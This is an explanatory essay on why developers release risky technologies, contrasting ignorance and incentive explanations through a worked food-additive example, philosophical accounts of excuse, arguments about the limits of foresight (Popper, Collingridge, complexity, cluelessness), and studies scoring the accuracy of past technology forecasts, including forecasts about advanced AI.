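# Foresight, ignorance and incentives in the development of transformative technology

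## Two explanations of why developers take risks with new technology

A transformative technology is one whose wide use changes how a whole society works. Electricity and the car are the usual examples, and many people now include advanced AI. A technology's developer is the firm, laboratory or state that builds it and decides when to release it. Developers have released products that turned out to be very harmful. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) cite the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the tobacco companies that kept selling cigarettes after their own research had linked them to cancer. Some AI companies are now building technology that their own leaders call dangerous.

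People usually explain why developers take risks with new technology in one of two ways. Either the developer did not know about the harm, or it knew enough and went ahead because others would bear the harm or because a rival would have gone first. Grey and Segerie classify the first kind of case as "accidents" and the second as "indifference", which sorts cases by what the developer knew. But a developer can be ignorant of a harm that it would have caused even if it had known, so it is better to ask what would have changed its conduct.

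On the ignorance explanation, the developer was unaware of the risk or misjudged it, and would have held back if better informed. On the incentive explanation, the developer would have gone ahead even if well informed, and only different incentives would have stopped it. A less common case is the value explanation, in which the developer sees the risk, is exposed to it too, and still judges the benefits worth it. Neither better information nor a different division of the harms would have changed its decision.

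"Different payoffs" should mean that the developer pays for the harm it does to others, or that rivals can no longer profit from its restraint. Either change removes the feature on which the incentive explanation rests. A large enough bribe would stop almost anyone, so it would prove nothing. Economists call harm that the developer does not pay for an externality. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, says externalities occur when people's decisions to consume, produce or invest affect others who are not directly involved, and prices do not fully capture the costs.

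### A firm and its additive

Suppose a food company gains 10 units of value from selling an additive that harms other people by 30 and the company itself by 1, perhaps because some of its staff eat the product. The managers wrongly believe the additive is harmless, so they expect to gain 10 and sell it. The net loss to the company and everyone else is 21.

If the managers knew the truth, their expected gain would fall from 10 to 9 and they would still sell, so their ignorance, though real, does not explain the sale. If the company's own share of the harm were 12 instead of 1, informed managers would expect to lose 2 and would keep the additive off the market, so in that case ignorance would explain the sale.

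To test the incentive explanation, suppose the company's own harm is 1 again but it is liable for the 30 that falls on others. Informed managers then expect 10 − 1 − 30 = −21, so they stop selling the additive. They had kept it on sale because others bore that harm.

Managers who still believe that the harm is zero expect to pay no damages, so liability alone does not change their decision. With the original figures, the sale stops only if managers both know the true harm and are liable for it. The table shows the managers' expected gain in each case.

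| Company's own harm | What the managers believe | Company not liable | Company liable for harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is zero | +10, sells | +10, sells |
| 1 | The truth | +9, sells | −21, stops |
| 12 | Harm is zero | +10, sells | +10, sells |
| 12 | The truth | −2, stops | −32, stops |

This is why the definition of the incentive explanation includes the words "even if well informed". If a regulator imposed liability, saw no change and concluded that the company's only problem was ignorance, the regulator would be half wrong. In practice, liability may also prompt managers to find out more. The economist Knight (1921) observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that modern society is organised on the theory that people predict the future better when they bear the results themselves, though he added that one might doubt whether this is true.

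Real managers are seldom certain that a harm will occur. Let *b* be the company's gain, *s* the harm to itself, *e* the harm to others and *p* the managers' estimate of the probability of harm. If they care only about the average outcome, they sell when *b* > *ps*, or, under liability, when *b* > *p*(*s* + *e*). Whenever *s* is smaller than *b*, the first condition holds for every *p*, so evidence about the probability of harm cannot change the decision of a company that is not liable. With *s* at 12 and no liability, the managers sell if they put the chance of harm below about 83%. With *s* at 1 and full liability, the threshold is about 32%. A fully liable company whose managers put the chance at 20% would therefore sell, expecting to gain 3.8, and if the harm then turned out to be certain, ignorance would again be the right explanation.

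Rivals can produce the same result as an externality. Suppose a competitor will sell the same additive whatever the company does, and the company will suffer a harm of 12 in either case. It then ends up 12 worse off if it holds back but only 2 worse off if it sells. Fully informed managers would sell, and a rule that bound both firms would stop them.

The value explanation would apply to owners who know all the figures, would pay all the damages, and think an additive that keeps food from spoiling is worth more than 31. Neither the facts nor liability would deter them. But a developer that shares in the danger does not necessarily fit this explanation. A company that bears 9 of the harm, while 30 falls on others, will still sell for a gain of 10, and liability would stop it. A developer can therefore sincerely point to its own exposure while leaving most of the harm out of its calculations.

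### Merton's list, and two words that writers confuse

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which set out five sources of such consequences. The journalist Rob Norton summarises them in Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* and gives ignorance and error as the most pervasive. The others are what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", basic values, and the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that proves false because it changes people's behaviour. Norton's example of such a prediction is the warnings of mass starvation that helped spur gains in farm productivity.

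Merton's immediate interest looks like the incentive explanation, but it differs from an externality. In Norton's account, a person acting from immediate interest wants the intended result so much that he chooses to ignore the other consequences, which may well ruin him. An externality does not require anyone to ignore consequences. The additive company's managers can study the 30 in full detail and go on selling, because other people bear it. Showing a person acting from immediate interest how he is about to harm himself might change his mind, but showing the managers the 30 would not change theirs.

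Basic values also differ somewhat from the value explanation. Norton's example is the Protestant ethic of hard work and asceticism, which Merton thought led to its own decline by making its followers rich. Those followers had not weighed up the decline and accepted it, whereas a developer who fits the value explanation has weighed up the risks and accepted them.

Merton chose the word "unanticipated" in 1936, but in his later *Social Theory and Social Structure* he used "unintended" as though it meant the same, and most social scientists followed him. The words differ because people can foresee a consequence they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes a drug does not intend its side effects, but expects them and weighs them against the cure. Norton opens by treating the two words as equivalent, then describes the unwanted children that result from a ban on abortion as an unintended consequence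 "but not an unforeseen one."

Calling harm "unintended" suggests that nobody foresaw it, which is convenient for people in power. In *Papers on the War* (1972), Daniel Ellsberg attacked the popular view that American presidents had stumbled into Vietnam one small step at a time. He found that civilian and military specialists had told the presidents in detail what to expect, and that the presidents went on because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. In *Why Nations Fail*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly criticize the "ignorance hypothesis", the idea that poor countries stay poor because their rulers do not know better. The hypothesis appeals to advisers because it implies that advice would solve the problem. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that many rulers impoverished their people because they could get away with it and grow rich.

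Even so, some claims of ignorance are honest. Many effects of a transformative technology come from the separate choices of millions of people, and when harm arises this way, nobody planned the total and probably few people foresaw it. By contrast, organisations usually state their purposes and procedures, which is one reason Merton preferred to study organised action. A developer's decision to release a product is organised action, unlike the behaviour of the millions of people who then use it, so one can ask what the people who made the decision expected.

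### Known odds, unknown odds and outcomes that nobody imagined

The phrase "better information" is also imprecise, because people can lack knowledge in different ways. Knight used "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, by calculation or from past statistics, as it is in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others and count. He noticed that the distinction makes no difference to how people act in a single decision, since they turn an opinion into something like a probability and act on it. In the additive example, the sum would be the same whether the 20% came from a thousand trials or a manager's hunch.

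If trials had been run, someone could have told the managers the results, but without trials nobody knew the correct figure. Official advice often hides this ignorance. Stirling's *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010) describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many reported tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by several orders of magnitude and could together support almost any ranking of the technologies.

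Sometimes people have not even thought of an outcome, let alone estimated its odds. Knight accepted that some events are so unexpected by anyone that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Stirling calls this state ignorance, in which "we don't know what we don't know", while Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call it limited awareness. They describe a conservationist, based on an Australian case from the 1920s, who is deciding whether to release a moth that eats prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may or may not eat the cactus, but not that it may become a pest itself. The real moth cleared the cactus, though some other species that Australians imported to control pests did worse.

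A developer may be unaware of a risk that others know about. Steele and Stefánsson note that when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect on the climate played no part in the choice between water and coal, although scientists had discovered the possibility of man-made warming in the previous century. Stirling says that the authorities first learned of the harm to the ozone layer through early warnings from dissenters, before anyone had formally described it as a possible risk. A developer may not know of a risk because nobody told it, because nobody ran the test, or because nobody could have known. The ignorance explanation can be true in each case, but it is a claim about the limits of foresight only in the last. That claim underlies the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown.

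### Explaining a release and excusing it

Explaining why a developer took a risk does not settle whether anyone should blame it. Fernando Rudy-Hiller's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) defines an excuse as a consideration that blocks blame for someone who has done wrong. His *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, in the same encyclopedia, draws a distinction that is central to the additive example. A person acts from ignorance if she would not have acted had she known, and merely in ignorance if she would have done the same. Philosophers usually assume that only acting from ignorance can excuse. On that assumption, the managers in the original example have no excuse, however sincere their mistake.

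The distinction goes back to Aristotle, who wrote in Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a drunk man acts in ignorance, but because of the drink and not because of his ignorance. He added that someone who feels no regret on learning what he has done did not act involuntarily. Companies can easily profess regret, so whether they keep selling once they know of the harm is better evidence of what they would have done had they known earlier. This evidence is imperfect, because by then they have factories and customers, and stopping costs more than never starting would have.

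Acting from ignorance does not always excuse a person. Aristotle, in *Book 5*, counts mistakes made because of ignorance as excusable, but Grgić, in *Aristotle on when Ignorance is an Excuse*, reads him, at least at first glance, as also requiring that the ignorance came about in the right way. In Rudy-Hiller's example, John presses what he takes for a light switch, but it starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. He would not have pressed it had he known. But if he had thrown away the instructions or walked past a warning sign, most philosophers would still blame him. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act". A developer that skips a safety test and then truthfully reports that it found no danger is in much the same position.

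Philosophers disagree about how far back the blame should reach. Michael Zimmerman argues that John is to blame for throwing away the instructions only if he knew at that moment that doing so was wrong, which would excuse many careless people. Others think he is to blame if he should and could have known better. The kind of ignorance may matter too. Alexander Guerrero would excuse someone with a blameless false belief, but not someone who wonders whether an act is wrong, leaves the question open and does it anyway. A developer that releases a product while its staff are still arguing about whether it is safe looks more like the second person.

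Developers can also use incentives as an excuse, saying that they had no real choice because a rival would have gone first. Aristotle's nearest case is the captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm. No one does that willingly in the abstract, but any sensible person would do it to save the crew, and the captain does it more or less voluntarily when he acts. Aristotle forgives people who give in to pressure that no human being could withstand, but he also thought that a person should die rather than do certain things.

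## Arguments that long-run effects cannot be foreseen

A developer who says that nobody could have known about a harm means that more testing and better advice would not have revealed it. There are four main arguments that this is often true of a technology's long-run effects. They concern the growth of knowledge, the timing of evidence, the complexity of society and the number of remote consequences of any act.

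### Popper and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the broadest argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), against the idea, which he found in Marx among others, that social scientists can predict history by discovering its laws or trends. McDonough (2021) summarizes it in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, and there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough's example is Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the trends of his day and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

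Popper thought it nearly self-evident that future knowledge is unpredictable, since anyone who could describe a future discovery would already have made it. He also developed a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he inferred that no society can predict its own future knowledge. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, adds that people often lack even the concepts that a later discovery will require. The scientists of antiquity, for example, would not have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them.

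But Rescher also allows that we can sometimes predict that someone will make a certain discovery, even though we cannot say what it will contain. That is often enough for planning, since a government can plan for cheaper batteries without knowing the chemistry. And even if history depends strongly on new knowledge, not every feature of it has to. Popper accepted this, saying that his argument ruled out predicting developments only so far as the growth of knowledge influences them, and that social scientists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. Most predictions in natural science are conditional in this way. Astronomers can predict eclipses outright because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of any society.

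Popper held that trends, unlike universal laws, can reverse when the conditions behind them change. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, the blogger vmasrani uses this distinction to argue against longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to effects on the far future. vmasrani argues that climate scientists can forecast a century ahead because they rely on physical laws, while people who forecast superintelligent AI only extend trends such as the growth of computing power. The post responds to Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree.

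Daniel's argument is the stronger one here. We can use physical laws to roughly estimate how much the planet will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide, but how much people emit by 2100 depends on policies and inventions of the kind Popper thought unpredictable. Climate scientists therefore make separate forecasts for different levels of emissions. AI forecasters can do the same for different levels of computing power, but their forecasts will be much weaker because no well-tested law connects computing power with effects on society.

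Popper's argument also leaves room for predicting limits that follow from well-tested laws. We can predict, for example, that no invention will give out more energy than it takes in. Predictions of limits are much less reliable when they rest only on the absence of a known method. For example, after the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan wrote that there was very probably no appreciable subatomic energy to tap.

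It may be easier to foresee kinds of effect than particular effects. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl, paraphrasing Isaac Asimov, said that a good story should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". Someone who expected most families to own a car could have predicted crowded roads without knowing anything about later engines. Such forecasts are vague, and Rescher thinks they have to be. We may estimate that a tree is 25 feet tall, be quite sure it is between 20 and 30, and be completely sure only that it is between an inch and 100 yards. In the same way, a forecaster who says a technology will change how people work is very likely to be right but tells a regulator very little.

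These arguments do not excuse ignorance of harm that a product already causes. If an additive is poisonous, a laboratory can find that out today. Popper's argument excuses a developer only where the harm depends on something people have yet to discover, such as a new use for the product or a new way of abusing it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Popper concluded from his argument that governments should practise what he called piecemeal social engineering, pursuing one goal at a time so that they can notice bad side effects and correct them. This works only if the side effects can still be corrected when they appear. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that by the time a technology's side effects appear, it is often too late to correct them.

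Collingridge argues that early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but do not know enough about its social effects to know what to change. Later they know the effects, but by then industries, laws and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He mentions a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time the more lasting problems were plain, whole towns depended on the car.

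The two premises do not quite establish a dilemma. Let *K* be the date when there is enough evidence of harm to justify a change, and *L* the date when change becomes too expensive. Control fails only if *L* comes before *K*. If *K* comes first, there is a period when people know what is wrong and can afford to fix it. Collingridge proposed delaying *L*. Since ignorance is unavoidable, he said, people should prefer technologies they can monitor and correct, even if they perform somewhat worse. An electricity company that took this advice would favour small power stations it could build quickly and close cheaply.

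de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, objects to this remedy because designers need some idea of what might go wrong before they can make the right parts adjustable, which brings back the information problem. She adds that in practice flexibility often amounts to little more than periodic reviews, and that some harms cannot be prevented by adjusting the technology. A large quantum computer, for example, could break the encryption that protects today's data, and that threat comes from the machine's basic abilities. Her point about designers is less damaging than it looks, since a firm can recall a product without having foreseen the fault. The quantum case is more serious, because correctable technology helps with harms that people can undo, and the worst harms may be irreversible.

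Other critics doubt that so little can be known at the early stage. In effect, they argue that researchers can bring *K* forward. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose running experiments on technologies that do not yet exist. In work on driverless cars that began appearing in 2016, they asked people how a car should behave when it cannot avoid killing someone. People wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that put the passengers first. One of the studies gathered over 40 million decisions from around the world. The researchers had therefore found a conflict between private and public interests, and so a potential externality, before anyone could buy such a car.

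Rahwan and colleagues admit that people today may be bad at simulating people in the future. They also say that their method suits attitudes better than effects on land use or commuting, which are the slower kind of effect that Collingridge had in mind. Some ethicists imagine those effects instead, but the philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks they start with "if this happens" and end up treating it as a present problem, and so spend effort on unlikely scenarios. One response, which de Jong favours for the earliest stages, is to examine the promises that developers already make about a technology and the assumptions behind them.

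Technologies can sometimes also be changed at the late stage. From 1987 governments restricted and then phased out the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, decades after manufacturers had built a worldwide business on them. This was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes, whereas cities that have spread out around the car cannot replace it so easily.

The time society has between release and *L* therefore varies, and with software it can be short. The philosopher Seth Lazar discusses this in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, research on predicting which advertisements people would click could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of a conference. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom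 Lazar cites, argue that turning frontier research into products usually takes much longer. Developers partly control both dates, because they decide how much to test a product and how fast to spread it. A developer can therefore help create the dilemma it later complains of.

### Complexity, and forecasts that change what they forecast

Collingridge's information problem goes away if one waits. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1964 that in a complex enough system it never does, and that people may be unable to explain events even afterwards. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this argument to AI. He says that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He reasons that such outcomes depend on an unfathomable number of factors and on how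 people influence one another. The obstacle is missing data rather than randomness, and it prevents planners and AI systems alike from making the prediction.

An experiment also supports Sunstein's argument. *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts how 160 teams of researchers used machine learning and years of unusually rich data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would be doing the following year. Their models did only slightly better than chance. AI has improved greatly since then, so this result alone cannot settle what AI can predict. But Sunstein's argument rests on missing data, which a better model does not supply. He accepts that AI may give accurate ranges of probability and that some of these ranges will narrow, but insists that others never will, except for a system that knew "everything about everything". In his earlier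 *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, he was less firm, saying it was unresolved how far such limits might shrink. That seems the safer position, because how much data people can collect depends partly on future technology, which nobody can know in advance.

A more basic problem with generalizing from single lives to whole societies is that individual errors can cancel out. An insurer cannot say who will die next year, but it can predict quite accurately how many will. If each person's outcome has a standard deviation of *σ* and the outcomes are independent, the average over *N* people has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*N*, which for a million people is a thousandth of *σ*. Failing to predict one family's fortunes is therefore no reason to expect failure in predicting the average for a million families.

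But this works only when people's outcomes are independent, and social influence, which Sunstein emphasizes, can make them correlated. If the outcomes of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below *σ*√*ρ*, however many people there are. With a correlation of just 0.01, the average over a million people has a standard deviation of about *σ*/10, a hundred times more than in the independent case. This is why market crashes, fashions and the uptake of a product that people want because their friends have it are harder to foresee than accident rates among strangers.

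People can also react to a forecast in ways that make it false. Merton gave an early description of such self-defeating predictions, and McDonough gives Marx as an example. By publishing his account of capitalism's weaknesses, Marx showed capitalists how to avoid the revolution he predicted.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast. Suppose that a new machine will put 30% of an industry's workers out of a job if nobody gives a warning, and that each percentage point of losses in a published forecast prompts enough retraining to prevent half a point. A forecast of 30% would then lead to losses of only 15%. A forecaster who knows how people will respond can solve *x* = 30 − *x*/2 and publish 20%, which will prove correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists as long as the outcome changes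 with the forecast without sudden jumps.

Governments do not always respond smoothly to forecasts. Suppose that the government will ban the machine only if forecast job losses are above 10%. Any forecast above 10% then leads to no losses, and any forecast of 10% or less leads to losses of 30%, so no published number can be right. The statement that 30% will lose their jobs unless the government bans the machine is still true. A warning that does not come true may therefore have been a good one.

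Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would discriminate against minorities, and Lazar credits their warnings with keeping the harm smaller than their work had led people to fear. He may be right, but he can't compare this outcome with what would have happened without the warnings, and the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the fears were exaggerated. He thinks some other warnings were simply wrong, such as the early claim that recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in "filter bubbles" of opinions they agreed with.

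### Cluelessness

Even if forecasters overcame all these difficulties for the next fifty years, they would still have to forecast the centuries after that. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman's point is that many ordinary acts also change who is born, by affecting who meets whom and when they have children, and the differences spread through later generations. The unforeseeable consequences of an act may therefore be vastly larger than the foreseeable ones. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, as consequentialists believe, we seem to have almost no idea which acts are right.

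The usual reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and there is no more reason to expect it in one case than in the other. Suppose helping does 1 unit of visible good, and its remote effects are equally likely to be worth +1,000 or −1,000. The chance that helping turns out for the best is only a half, but its expected value is +1, so one should help. Lenman distrusted this appeal to indifference, partly because unknown possibilities can be divided up in more than one way, and the odds depend on the division. Hilary Greaves answered in *Cluelessness* (2016) that a modest version of the principle of indifference is enough here, since for every remote effect that helping might have, there is a matching possibility for walking past.

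She also described a harder kind of case, complex cluelessness, in which there are definite reasons to expect an act's long-run effects to be good, other definite reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other. Her example is giving money to prevent malaria, which saves children's lives and may thereby change the size of the population. That change could be good or bad for later generations. The reasons on each side are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

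On the earlier figures, if the chance that the remote effects are good is *p*, the expected value of the act is 1 + 1,000(2*p* − 1). At a *p* of 45% it is −99, and at 55% it is +101. The visible unit of good determines whether the act is worth doing only if *p* is almost exactly a half. A best guess for *p* would give an answer, but a slightly different guess could give the opposite one. Greaves takes seriously the view that a reasonable person should hold a range of probabilities in such a case, and then the calculation may favour neither option. One of her critics, vmasrani, objects that people have used complex cluelessness to attack charities that rely on measured results.

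Transformative technologies nearly always fall into the harder class. Cheap electricity makes people richer, but for a long time it also polluted the air and warmed the climate. Almost any such technology has similar considerations on both sides, so nobody can safely assume that its remote effects cancel out. But this does little to excuse a developer, who can be clueless about a product's total effects over a thousand years and still know that it will poison its users next year. Lenman took the argument as a reason to reject consequentialism, not as a reason to disregard foreseeable harm.

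### What the arguments imply for forecasts of advanced AI

Fisher and Severini (2025) apply such doubts to AI in *Making AI Inevitable*. They divide commentators into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, and argue that technical knowledge cannot settle the dispute. The dispute depends on whether non-biological intelligence is possible and how we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will keep accelerating.

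The dispute about acceleration illustrates Popper's objection to predicting from trends. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off along an S-shaped curve, but he believes that new technologies will keep replacing old ones, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis thinks that progress as a whole follows an S-curve too. It is hard to tell from past data who is right, because the lower half of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. Modis has also misjudged where an S-curve would level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected a ceiling of around 72%, but use in the United States has since passed 90%.

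Fisher and Severini go too far in saying only that the answers are not open to scientific proof. We can record which tasks a system can do without defining intelligence, and such records have accumulated quickly. Lazar, for instance, describes how older models used the same amount of computation on every word and could not easily go back on a bad start. These limits had looked built in, but newer models that reason at length before answering removed them. Such evidence bears directly on what AI will be able to do, but less on what society will do with it, where Fisher and Severini's doubts are stronger.

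They also describe a forecast that may be self-fulfilling. If governments and companies believe that very capable AI is inevitable, each has a strong motive to build it first, and their race could make it inevitable. A mistaken belief about the future would then be part of the incentive to race.

Lazar responds to the doubters by giving up on predicting overall outcomes. He proposes asking instead what hazards and opportunities would follow if AI systems gained certain abilities in a society much like the present one. He calls the range of futures we can understand this way the "technological horizon". AI agents that carry out tasks for their users are well within it. Large platform companies already dominate the economy in which those agents will work, so he expects the agents to concentrate power further, though he does not claim this is inevitable.

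Lazar thinks that whether transformative AI lies inside the horizon depends on whether it comes from systems broadly similar to today's and enters a world broadly similar to today's. He thinks both conditions are likely to hold. The second is less secure, because AI that rapidly changes every part of society will soon change the world it entered. Lazar recognizes this difficulty and suggests tracing how AI would move society step by step from the present instead of imagining the end state. This method should work best for the first steps.

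Popper's argument is strongest where AI speeds up science. Lazar compares predicting the results of unconstrained scientific progress to predicting what would follow from a genie's offer of infinite wishes. Forecasts about who will own and control AI systems, or about what fraudsters will do with them, depend much less on future discoveries.

### What each argument leaves predictable

A developer can cite these arguments only for the effects that they cover.

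| Argument | Out of reach, if the argument is sound | Still predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Popper on future knowledge | Events that depend on what people have yet to discover | Harm that a product already causes, limits set by well-tested laws, broad kinds of effect, and what would happen under stated conditions |
| The Collingridge dilemma | Most social effects before a technology is in wide use | People's first reactions to it, and which designs will be expensive to reverse |
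| Complexity and reactions to forecasts | Particular outcomes, and totals where people strongly influence one another | Averages over people who act independently, some ranges of probability, and what will happen if nobody responds to a warning |
| Cluelessness | Whether all the effects of a technology, added up over centuries, will be good or bad | Specific harms within the next few years or decades |

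## How well past forecasts of technology have done

Researchers who have checked old long-range technology forecasts report accuracy rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted as right. The rates also depend on whether forecasters were predicting that a technology would exist, how quickly people would adopt it, or how it would affect society.

### Whether a technology arrives

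In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti, two US Army research managers, gathered predictions about the year 2020 from five authors who wrote in the 1990s, one of them a novelist. They reduced these to 81 statements, such as that a robot vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements they felt competent to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A prediction counted as true if a working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use in any developed country. The average score was 0.76.

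Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a harder test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as a success only if the gap between the predicted and actual dates was no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a 1990 forecast that a technology would arrive in 2000 would pass only if the technology arrived between 1997 and 2003. If it arrived in 1993, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of longer ones. People seem to be much better at foreseeing that something will be built than at saying when. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while statistical methods were best at predicting the date.

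The 76% figure is still generous, partly because an army can make a forecast come true by funding the technology. Kott and Perconti also scored only what the forecasters had predicted, not the technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, and they call this the most serious limitation of their study. An army whose forecasters got all 81 statements right could still lose a war to a weapon that was not on the list. The list also includes contradictory forecasts, and such a pair scores about half whatever happens. For example, the novelist put an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while a defence analyst said there would be no such guns on land or in the air.

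Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87 in the Army study, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. An older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts rated each one for Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged fewer than half to be good and timely. About 80% of those in computing and communications were right. The panel rated cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business among the best forecasts, and human hibernation and digging mines with nuclear explosives among the worst.

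Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They printed a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour. They must therefore have given each of the main 100 a probability above 83%, but only about 45 came true.

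Albright suspected that computing forecasts did well because the falling cost and rising power of computers were already clear in 1967. Other industries have such trends too. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT tested several formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies and concluded that progress in many industries is predictable. But a trend supports forecasts only of the thing it measures. The historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling and extended the pattern to human thought in general. Fisher and Severini recount that he concluded the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

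The largest of these studies, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), collected 761 usable forecasts, made at least ten years ahead, from 16 government, United Nations and think-tank documents. Of the 435 that Mullins could check, 152 (35%) succeeded under the 30% rule. She estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as forecasts for ten, but the rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts, such as nine years on a thirty-year forecast compared with three on a ten-year one. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%, but all 61 of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report.

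Open Philanthropy, which commissioned this work, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why we can learn so little from old forecasts. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and there is usually no record of what an ordinary informed person would have guessed, so nobody can tell which predictions were hard. Many forecasts are also too vague to score. For example, the 1964 report predicted that by 2000 automation would extend to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might include a chess computer or might exclude everything built before 2020.

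### How fast it spreads

A technology that exists in one laboratory has hardly any effect on society. The Army researchers deliberately ignored adoption because it depends on markets and wars as well as on the technology, so their result doesn't show how well adoption can be forecast. Adoption matters in judging another 1964 forecast, that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

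There is some evidence that people can foresee the adoption of technologies about ten years ahead. The forecasting project TechCast asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrial countries. William Halal reported in 2013 that its forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by one to three years. But this was the project's own assessment, and it apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30% adoption.

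Forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons have been tested more carefully and over a longer period. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) revisited forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about twenty countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power, after a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 the forecasters also judged how likely various countries were to lose territory or see their borders change.

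Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The table compares specialists and non-specialists with a rule that gives every case the same probability, equal to how often the event turned out to happen. This rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

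| Forecast | Years ahead | Specialists | Non-specialists | Same probability for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Changed borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Changed borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Changed borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well even 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists averaged 52% and 13%. The specialists spent about a minute on each country, so they could probably have done better.

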